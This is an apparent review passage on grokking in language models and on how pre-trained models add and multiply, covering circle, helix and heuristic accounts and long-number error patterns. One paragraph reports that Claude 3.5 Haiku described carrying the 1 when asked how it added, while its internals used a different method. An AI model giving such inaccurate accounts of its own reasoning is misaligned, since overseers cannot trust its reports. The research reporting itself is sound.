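Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, kept the original definition of grokking but changed the task, training one-layer transformers from scratch to classify film reviews from the IMDB dataset. To delay generalisation, they multiplied the initial weights by ten and used a small weight decay, much as Liu and colleagues had done with handwritten digits. Training accuracy soon neared 100%, while test accuracy stayed at the 50% expected from guessing until about 350,000 steps, when it jumped to about 87%.

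Their own estimate of the delay explains why this recipe works. Once the training loss is near zero, only weight decay still changes the weights, which shrink roughly in proportion to exp(−γt), where γ is the decay rate. If the network generalises when its weights reach size w*, starting from size w₀, the wait is

t ≈ ln(w₀/w*) / γ.

Starting with weights ten times larger delays generalisation by an extra 2.3/γ, and halving the weight decay γ doubles that extra delay. Much of the delay is therefore the time weight decay takes to shrink the enlarged weights.

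Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest training set with which a model fits its training data and reaches its normal final test accuracy. Varma and colleagues had found a similar, fairly sharp threshold for modular addition. On the film reviews, accuracy instead climbed gradually, from about 67% below the supposed threshold to about 80%. With reviews from Yelp, cutting the data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%. "Critical" is a strong word for such gradual changes. Larger networks needed more reviews. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that grokking also occurs in large language models but that abundant data and stronger regularisation hide it. Their experiments can't test this, because the networks were small classifiers that saw the same reviews repeatedly.

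*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small language model could copy at different points in its pre-training. The model was a 12-layer transformer with 162 million weights, trained on 40 billion tokens of text. Each test input contained 50 sequences of random tokens followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to continue with the rest of that sequence. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

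When the models learned to copy depended on the number of weight updates. Models trained with batches of 32, 64 and 128 all learned after about 38,000 updates, although they had read very different amounts of text by then. With dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the surge in copying ability came earlier, at 10 billion tokens.

The loss averages over everything in ordinary prose, and copying random strings contributes little to it, so a flat loss curve does not mean that the model had memorised its training text. The delay may be the time the model needed to learn a skill that barely affects the loss. The experiment is still a better test of distribution shift than most, because web text hardly ever contains strings of random tokens. A model that copies them has therefore learned an operation that does not depend on which tokens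 it receives.

### Ten snapshots of one large model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) claim in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that grokking occurs in a full-sized language model. They used OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes.

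The researchers took ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million, and four subjects: mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each subject they sampled 10,000 passages from OLMoE's own training text and measured the loss on them at every checkpoint. A passage counts as memorised from step t* if, at that checkpoint and all later ones,

loss ≤ ε and |loss − final loss| ≤ δ.

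They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each subject, so that 20–25% of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then ran standard benchmarks. They first removed the 10% of benchmark questions that were most likely to have appeared in OLMoE's training data.

In each subject, benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the number of memorised passages had grown, and this took longer for mathematics and code than for the other two subjects. Passages also reached a low loss at different times. Li and colleagues propose that large models undergo local grokking, in which the model memorises one group of passages and improves on related questions much later. They conclude that a large model has no single moment of grokking.

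To show this, they grouped the training passages by the step from which they counted as memorised, and the benchmark questions by the step from which the model answered them consistently. They then matched each group of passages with one group of questions, using a program that scores how similar texts are in meaning and an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), gives these delays for four pairs of groups in mathematics.

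| Passages memorised from step | Matched questions consistently right from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

They interpret the growing delay as a sign that harder material takes longer both to memorise and to generalise from.

### What "memorised" means here

In modular addition, memorising means answering every training example correctly. The OLMoE study uses a much looser threshold, a loss (ε) that ranged from 1.5 to 2.0 in the chemistry experiments. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 2.0 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average. A model can reach that level on an easily predicted passage without having stored any of it.

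The model may not yet have trained on a passage when its loss on that passage settles. If the sampled passages are spread evenly through a single pass over the data, the model had trained on only about one in 220 of them by step 5,000, and one in nine by step 125,000. Most passages in the first two groups were therefore probably new to the model when their loss settled. Predicting unseen text well is a form of generalisation, so what looks like memorising followed by generalising may involve no memorising. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model's loss can settle before it reaches the data, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation.

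### A jump that the grouping creates

The sudden rise in each pair's benchmark curve is largely a result of how the questions are grouped. A group contains exactly the questions that the model answers consistently from a certain step on, so accuracy on that group has to be low just before that step and high afterwards.

The same would happen if the model learned nothing. Suppose that at every checkpoint it guesses the answers to 1,000 questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. About 62 of them will be wrong at step 735,000 and right at the last three checkpoints. As a group, those questions go from 0% accuracy at step 735,000 to 100% from step 855,000 on, which looks as if the model suddenly learned them. The rule used for OLMoE, which allows one later error if the question was right often enough, would place most of them in the group for step 855,000.

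Matching groups of passages with groups of questions can also produce some of the delay. The published pairs start from the four earliest groups of passages, which have the most later groups of questions available to match. If nine groups of passages were matched with nine groups of questions at random, all four of the earliest would be matched with a later group about one time in five. The matching for OLMoE was not random, but it does not establish that training on those passages caused the improvement on those questions.

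The curves for whole subjects avoid the pairing, but the analysis concentrates on questions that the model answers consistently by the end, which favours a late rise in accuracy. A better test would group the questions by something other than this model's results, such as topic, and check whether each group's accuracy still jumps.

### Following the experts

Li and colleagues then study what changes inside the model after the loss has settled. For each passage, they rank the experts in each layer by their share of the routing weight and keep the top ones until their shares add up to 70%. The passage's pathway is the list of experts kept across all layers.

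Pathway distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's. Suppose one passage uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, while another uses 3 and 5, then 9 and 2. Deleting expert 1 from the first layer and replacing expert 1 with expert 2 in the second turns the first pathway into the other, so the distance is 2. In OLMoE, the average distance between passages on the same subject rose early in training and fell after their loss had settled. The fall was steepest in the early layers, and the distance rose in the last layer. The changes were small, with the average over all subjects staying roughly between 525 and 555.

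The second measure, pathway consistency, compares neighbouring layers for a single passage. The router has a list of numbers for each expert, and the passage's routing embedding eₗ at layer l is the average of these lists, weighted by how much the passage uses each expert. With L layers, the formula is

C = 1 − (1/(L − 1)) · Σ cos(eₗ, eₗ₊₁) / (max cos + 10⁻⁸),

where the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are and the maximum is taken over all neighbouring pairs. With four layers and cosines of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, dividing by the largest gives 0.5, 1 and 1, so C is about 0.17.

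Despite its name, C is higher when the routing is less consistent, as the researchers state below the formula. Yet they report that consistency rises during training and correlates positively with accuracy. Either the calculation differs from the printed formula or the conclusion has the wrong sign. The formula also gives 0 whenever all the cosines are equal, whether all 0.9 or all 0.1, so it measures how evenly the similarity is spread over the layers more than how smooth the routing is.

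The table gives the correlations with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints. Validation loss is the loss on separate texts from the same subject.

| | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

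Li and colleagues propose the two pathway measures as a way to monitor generalisation with little extra computation and without running benchmarks. But they calculated the correlations only for checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, which leaves few of the ten checkpoints. The rank correlations for consistency are 0.949, 0.986, 0.975 and 0.949, which are the values that four, six, five and four checkpoints produce when two orderings agree perfectly except for one tie. Over so few checkpoints, anything that moves steadily in one direction correlates strongly with rising accuracy. The number of training steps does too, and the comparison should have included it.

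Several checks make the fall in pathway distance more credible. Li and colleagues found no steady fall in distance between mathematics and code passages, so the model was not simply routing all text more similarly. Differences in how evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. The researchers also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million weights from scratch, and its pathways changed in the same way. Its benchmark scores, measured without fine-tuning, again correlated with both measures.

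The paper's theoretical argument is weaker support. It bounds the error of a one-layer mixture of experts by its effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns it can fit. In the simplest case, with the regularisation constant set to 1, two inputs sent to different experts have an effective dimension of 1, while two inputs sent to the same expert, which processes them similarly, have 0.67. Sharing experts therefore tightens the bound. But the theorem assumes that routing stays fixed while the experts train, whereas the claim about OLMoE is that changes in routing during training cause generalisation.

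### Benchmarks and shifted inputs

Even a real late rise in benchmark accuracy would be weak evidence about distribution shift. Benchmark questions differ from web pages, but nobody has controlled how they differ. The model may have read thousands of similar questions with answers, or none. The OLMoE study removed questions that the model had probably seen word for word, but the model could still have seen reworded versions of the remaining questions or standard exercises of the same kind.

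The study also used each benchmark's questions unchanged. In the earlier cases, an experimenter altered one thing, such as the length of the numbers, and compared performance on the altered and unaltered inputs. Without such a comparison, a model that has learned a rule for chemistry problems can get the same score as one that has learned the usual form of chemistry questions.

### Grammar in dense models

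Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the OLMoE study defines grokking by training loss alone, without a validation split, and that fine-tuning before each benchmark makes it unclear whether pre-training caused the changes. The small model tested without fine-tuning only partly answers the second objection, since it is not OLMoE. Their own study used dense models, which have no experts, with 35, 60 and 130 million weights. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs with one difference, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

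For each pair, the researchers extracted the short phrase that contains the contrast. They put the pair in the exposed group if either version of the phrase occurred in the model's training text during the experiment, and in the unexposed group otherwise. They compared when the model reached 80% accuracy on each group in the first 2,000 training steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

Six of the benchmark's 67 grammatical contrasts met the selection criteria. In five of them, exposed pairs were learned before unexposed ones, while the sixth showed no lag. In the 60-million-weight model, the lag was between 100 and 900 steps, depending on the contrast and the random start. In most runs it was longer than chance would explain, judged against 1,000 random splits into groups of the same sizes. During the lag, a few attention heads began to attend more strongly from the word that changes to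 the word it has to agree with.

This is the cleanest held-out test in pre-training so far, because the researchers know which phrases the model read. But random splits don't control for how common the words are. A phrase is more likely to occur in 200 million tokens if its words are frequent, and a model learns frequent words sooner. The exposed group also includes phrases that the model read only near the end of the 2,000 steps, so exposure cannot explain every early success. Muckatira and colleagues point out that the model had read the same constructions with other words, so the unexposed pairs are not examples of unseen grammar. The shift is therefore mild, and the lag is far shorter than the plateaus in modular addition. The gap between the two groups narrows as training goes on, which suggests that the rule comes to extend to new phrases. In one run, however, the unexposed pairs for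 one of the contrasts did not reach 80% within the 2,000 steps.

### Sudden success in reinforcement learning

Language models also show sudden jumps in performance in a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this method on problems that a model could not solve at all.

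One study used *Manufactoria*, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape, and turned it into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. In one family of problems, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, failed all 128 attempts at each of these problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress either, because every attempt failed, which left no way to tell better attempts from worse ones.

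The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This training stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. At that rate, with 768 attempts per training step, a correct program appears about once every 13 steps. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on the family's 100 test problems.

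Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but they use the term in yet another sense. In modular addition, held-out accuracy rises after the network has fitted its training data. Here the model fails on the training problems throughout the plateau and learns to solve them only at the jump.

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain when such plateaus occur. In their model task, a simplified transformer has to apply L operations in the right order and is rewarded only if the final result is correct. Picking one of the L operations at random at every step gives the right order once in 27 attempts for L = 3, but once in 46,656 for L = 6, so beyond a certain length there is practically no signal to learn from.

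Learning the shorter problems in the same training set makes slightly longer ones solvable. The model progresses steadily if each difficulty level is only moderately harder than the last, but if the next level is many times longer, progress stops for a long time and then jumps. Language models trained on multiplication showed the same pattern. Accuracy rose one length after another when the training mixture included every number length, but when it included only a few widely spaced lengths, the longer problems stayed unsolved for long periods, and some never improved. A jump of this kind therefore reflects gaps in the training problems, and filling those gaps can remove it.

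The theory excludes operations like modular addition, where order does not matter. A solver can apply these operations in the wrong order and still earn the reward, so a correct answer is not good evidence that it followed the intended procedure.

Sun and colleagues also ran explicit OOD tests, mainly with programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a moving container. They distinguish three kinds of shift:

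- Harder versions of a known problem, such as smaller containers with more frequent collisions.
- New combinations. The model trains on rotating containers and on rotating objects, and the test has both at once.
- Problems that need a different idea, such as starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

Models trained by reinforcement learning did well on many problems of the first two kinds, though less well as complexity grew, and largely failed on the third. The most striking jump came on the *Manufactoria* problems, whereas the bouncing-ball family was designed for the tests of generalisation, so the two results together do not establish whether a skill that appears suddenly transfers better or worse than one learned gradually.

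## How pre-trained language models add numbers

Nanda and colleagues found that a small network adds by rotating points around a circle (the clock algorithm). Four studies from 2024 and 2025 examined how models trained on ordinary text add. They describe the method variously as a bag of heuristics, a set of waves, a helix and a pair of parallel paths. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier.

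Most of the experiments use numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens. Llama 3, for example, has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it answers 36 + 59 in one step, with the token for 95.

### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) used causal tracing to find which parts of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J 6B matter for solving bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation sign to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, neurons at that position produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, are enough for each of the four basic operations.

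Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 becomes highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the two operands are equal. The researchers classified the neurons automatically:

1. They recorded how active the neuron was for every pair of operands.
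2. For patterns in the result, they multiplied each value by how much the neuron favours the right answer to that problem.
3. They compared the pairs with the highest values with the pairs that fit a given pattern, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". If the overlap was above 60%, the neuron counted as an instance of that heuristic.

This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers drew up the list of patterns after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that it reflects what people find recognisable.

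In this account, the model gets 36 + 59 right because many neurons each slightly raise the scores of some answers, and these increases add up. For example, if one neuron adds a point to every number from 90 to 99, another to every odd number, and a third to every multiple of 5, then 95 gets three points and no other number gets more than two.

Ablations support the idea that the heuristics cause the answers. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. Accuracy fell no further because several other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the heuristics that fit a particular problem, brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced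 accuracy much less.

In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics on average, so the number of heuristics does not predict errors. These neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly lower for the problems the model got wrong, but the difference is too small to predict which sums will fail.

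Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia's public training checkpoints every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their role until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. The checkpoints showed no sign of one method replacing another, as happens in grokking. But the model already added well at step 23,000, so the analysis would have missed any earlier replacement.

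### Waves for size and remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of the held-out sums right. Using the logit lens, they found that its top prediction between layers 20 and 30 was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

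The researchers then took the scores that each layer gives to the numbers from 0 to 520 and broke them down into waves, the "Fourier features" of the title. A wave with a period of 2 can raise the scores of all odd numbers or all even ones. A wave with a period of several hundred rises and falls slowly, so it can raise the scores of numbers of about the right size but cannot single one out. The strongest waves, apart from the long ones, had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

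For 36 + 59, the waves with long periods favour numbers around 95. The wave with period 2 favours odd numbers and the wave with period 5 favours multiples of 5, which leaves 85, 95 and 105 as the nearest candidates. The waves with long periods only have to be accurate enough to favour 95 over 85 and 105.

To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, the researchers removed one kind at a time from the outputs of the attention layers, the neuron layers or both. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

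| Waves removed | From attention layers | From neuron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (remainder) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this split between the two kinds of layer. The model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100 when the neuron layers had no long waves. When the attention layers had no short waves, it was off by less than 6.

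The short waves come from pre-training. When GPT-2-small started from random weights and was trained on the sums, it reached only 54% accuracy. When the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a pre-trained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% with all five random starts. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch reached 94.4%, but it had no short waves and was often off by one.

Training on addition alone can also produce circles, depending on how the tokeniser splits numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models develop them when the answer takes several tokens, because they then have to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer is a single token, circles appear with some optimisers (the methods that adjust the weights) but not others. A network therefore does not always need the remainder rule for ordinary addition, and it may learn an approximate method if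 it does not have to compute remainders.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the strongest claim of a resemblance to grokked networks. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and accuracy was 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They propose that the list of values a model holds at the position of a number a is approximately

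h(a) = C · B(a), where B(a) contains a itself and, for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

C is a matrix fitted to the model. The entry a places the numbers along a line, and each pair of waves places them on a circle. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the researchers call this shape, which has four circles, a generalised helix.

According to the clock account, the model adds the angles of 36 and 59 on every circle:

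| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line then separates 95 from 195.

To test whether the model uses this helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the list of activations at that number's position with the list for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The real list raised it by 8.34 in the best layer. A list rebuilt from the nine-part helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the lists vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the lists hurt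 the model's addition about as much as removing the whole lists.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last position. The neurons in layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model multiplies sines and cosines, so their evidence for the clock is that the model has the right inputs and intermediate result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum explained less of the computation, and they suspect this model also uses other methods.

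### Two paths in a production model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a set of 30 million features to substitute for the model's neuron layers. Each feature is active on few inputs, which makes it easier to interpret than an ordinary neuron.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 + 59. The rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The exact path uses only the last digits. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When researchers asked the model how it had got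 the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1 instead.

The "6 and 9" feature also works in text that contains no visible sum. In one example, the model had to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the answer changed to 1998. The "6 and 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45.

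This tests distribution shift because the way the problem appears changes completely while the arithmetic stays the same. The example is also hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same information. The short waves, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the heuristics for remainders and the exact path concern the last digit. The long waves, the helix's line, the heuristics for ranges and the rough path concern the size of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that waves in a, b and a + b describe the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons fairly well. If a wave with period 10 peaks at results ending in 5, a neuron that switches on only near its peak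 would look like a heuristic for "the result ends in 5".

Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent rules that each make certain answers more likely, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an intermediate result, the helix for the sum, that later layers use. The difference may come partly from the models, since the first group mainly studied Llama 3 8B and the second mainly studied GPT-J. But the choice of model can't fully explain it, because Nikankin and colleagues report similar rules in GPT-J.

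The accounts also differ on how a model finds the last digit. In the clock account, the model rotates points on a circle, while Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to look up pairs of digits. Both methods give the same answers on all sums, and the experiments on GPT-J don't distinguish between them because they did not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines. A model that memorises the table of 100 digit pairs has a complete rule for last digits, so the distinction between memorising and computing is less sharp here than it was for the modular addition table.

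Finally, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attention layers compute remainders, whereas in GPT-J and Llama 3 most of the attention heads involved copy numbers and the neurons do the computing. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition, which may have changed how it adds. Also, some late attention heads in GPT-J pass the finished sum to the output, and similar heads in GPT-2-XL could look as if they were computing remainders.

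Pre-trained language models only partly resemble grokked networks. Both place numbers on circles, but a language model's periods come from decimal notation, and it also has to track the size of numbers, which a network that only adds modulo 113 does not need to do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for concepts that wrap around, such as hours on a clock.

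### The same sum in words and in code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for a calculation when it is written as symbols ("36 + 59 ="), as a word problem or as Python code. The study ranked neurons by importance separately for each format. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap shrank as the study included less important ones. The shared neurons also tended to implement the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats.

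The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from how strongly the shared neurons are active, not from a separate circuit for each format.

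The copied activity came from a run that was about to give the right answer, so it probably carried much of that answer. The experiment shows that the last stage can work in every format, but not what goes wrong before it. The study is from 2026 but tested models from 2024, and all the answers were single tokens. The evidence suggests that when a problem is worded in a new way, the model still has the same heuristics but does not always use them properly.

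### Larger numbers

If a model adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, its errors should be multiples of 10. When the estimate is off by more than about 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is no longer the correct sum. This tolerance stays the same as the numbers grow. It is about 5% of a sum near 95 but only 0.5% of a sum near 950, so larger sums need an estimate with a smaller percentage error.

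Measured errors fit the first part of this prediction. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, compared with 73% for Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model), 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's wrong numbers were too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by 10 in 27.9%. Sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low, which is evidence against missed carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the step that converts the helix into an answer, because the model also gives high scores to numbers 10 above and below the right one.

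None of the four accounts explains how a model adds numbers too long for one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers below 100, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read three digits as one token. With longer numbers, the model also has to line up the tokens of the two operands and carry from one group of digits to the next.

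Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits. There were 100 random problems for each length, and the prompt asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Small transformers ignored digits beyond their training length, but these models mostly made two other kinds of mistake:

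- Misalignment. The model shifts one number by a few places before adding, as if 555,555 + 123,456 were 5,555,550 + 123,456.
- Close carries. A column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model does not carry.

Together these explain 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Misalignment is related to how tokenisers split numbers. GPT-5's tokeniser splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 12,345 becomes 123 and 45, and the model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. However, models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall.

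Mistakes at different close carries appear to be almost independent. If the chance of a mistake at each is p, a model gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close carry, so with p = 2%, a model would get about 96% of 10-digit sums right but only 67% of 100-digit sums. A gradual decline in accuracy with length can therefore come from a correct procedure applied with occasional mistakes. Bie and colleagues found that this pattern fits Gemma 3 27B best and that several other models make fewer mistakes at the last close carry than it predicts.

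*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes a model of these slips called noisy quantisation. The carry into a column can be found by dividing the total of the digits in the next column to the right by 10, the total in the column after that by 100, and so on, then adding the results and rounding down. In 36 + 59, the units digits total 15, so the carry into the tens column is 15/10 = 1.5, rounded down to 1. Under noisy quantisation, the network estimates the unrounded sum with some random noise and then rounds it down.

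If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate for 36 + 59 almost never drops below 1 or reaches 2. For 36 + 53, the estimate is 0.9 before noise, and the noise raises it to 1 or more about 2.3% of the time, which gives 99 instead of 89. Bie and colleagues found the mistakes at column totals of 9 and 10, which lie closest to the boundary.

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from 2025, and their successors may well add more reliably. The newest models in these studies, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, are small and were tested on multiplication.

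### Multiplication

The clock algorithm can't multiply, because adding angles gives a sum. Replacing GPT-J's list for a number with the fitted helix also worked less well for multiplying by 1.5 than for adding. The heuristics transfer only partly, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. A model could still use a rough path and an exact path for products. For 36 × 59 = 2,124, 6 × 9 gives the last digit, 4, and an estimate gives a number slightly above 2,000. The middle digits are harder, since the tens digit alone depends on 3 × 9, 6 × 5 and the 5 carried from 6 × 9, which add up to 62. A model that multiplies this way should therefore give answers of about the right size with mistakes in the middle digits.

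*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from one-digit numbers to three digits by four. It checked how often a wrong digit in the tens column of the answer had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. A wrong digit picked at random would match about 44% of the time.

| Model, most accurate first | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
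|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed by only 1.1% on average. For 36 × 59, which is 2,124, a typical mistake in the tens digit would be 2,144 or 2,164, not 2,134. The ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns had fewer errors, and the digit was off by one in 64% and 85% of them, respectively.

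Noisy quantisation did not explain the mistakes on products of two-digit numbers, where the fitted curve did worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). The value that determines the carry can reach 17 in 99 × 99 but stays below 2 in a sum of two numbers. Errors were spread over the whole range instead of clustering near whole numbers. Accuracy still fell as the number of carries rose, for every problem size with enough examples to compare.

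Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B stores a digit's parity (odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself, which would fit representing numbers as waves of different periods. They looked only at the model's answers, so the internal mechanism is a guess. The smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate overall but kept the right parity less often, so keeping parity does not simply come with better multiplication.

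The results for Llama 3.2 are weaker evidence against the wave account than they look. Qwen models read each digit as a separate token, so a wave with a period of 2 can encode the parity of the tens digit. Llama 3 reads up to three digits as one token, so the same wave encodes only the parity of the last digit, because the parity of the tens digit repeats every 20 numbers. When Bolton and colleagues separated the digits with spaces so that Llama read them one at a time, the pattern still did not appear, which they suggest may be due to the model's low accuracy.

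## Sorting tasks and word problems with altered details

A language model that adds with a bag of heuristics can score almost perfectly until a problem requires an unusual combination of them. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied how such partial skills develop during training and how they fail when a problem changes slightly. They began with small transformers trained on arithmetic, where they could measure each skill separately, and then looked for similar failures in language models that solve word problems.

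### Digits learned from the top down

The main network had six layers and about 10.6 million weights, and it read every digit as a separate symbol. Its first task was to add four numbers between 0 and 999, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The researchers measured the error rate for each digit of the answer throughout training.

People add from the units column leftwards, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. Writing the answer backwards did not change this order, although each carry is then available when it is needed. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order learned faster. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that backward answers help addition extend to longer numbers, but the two results do not conflict, because here the training and test numbers had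 the same length.

The answers were close to the right sum long before the units digit was reliable. The errors were in the hundreds after about 1,500 steps and mostly below 20 after 60,000. When multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks instead learned the units digit early, while also learning from the highest digit downwards.

### Why the highest digit comes first

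Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value narrows down another. It is zero when the two values are independent.

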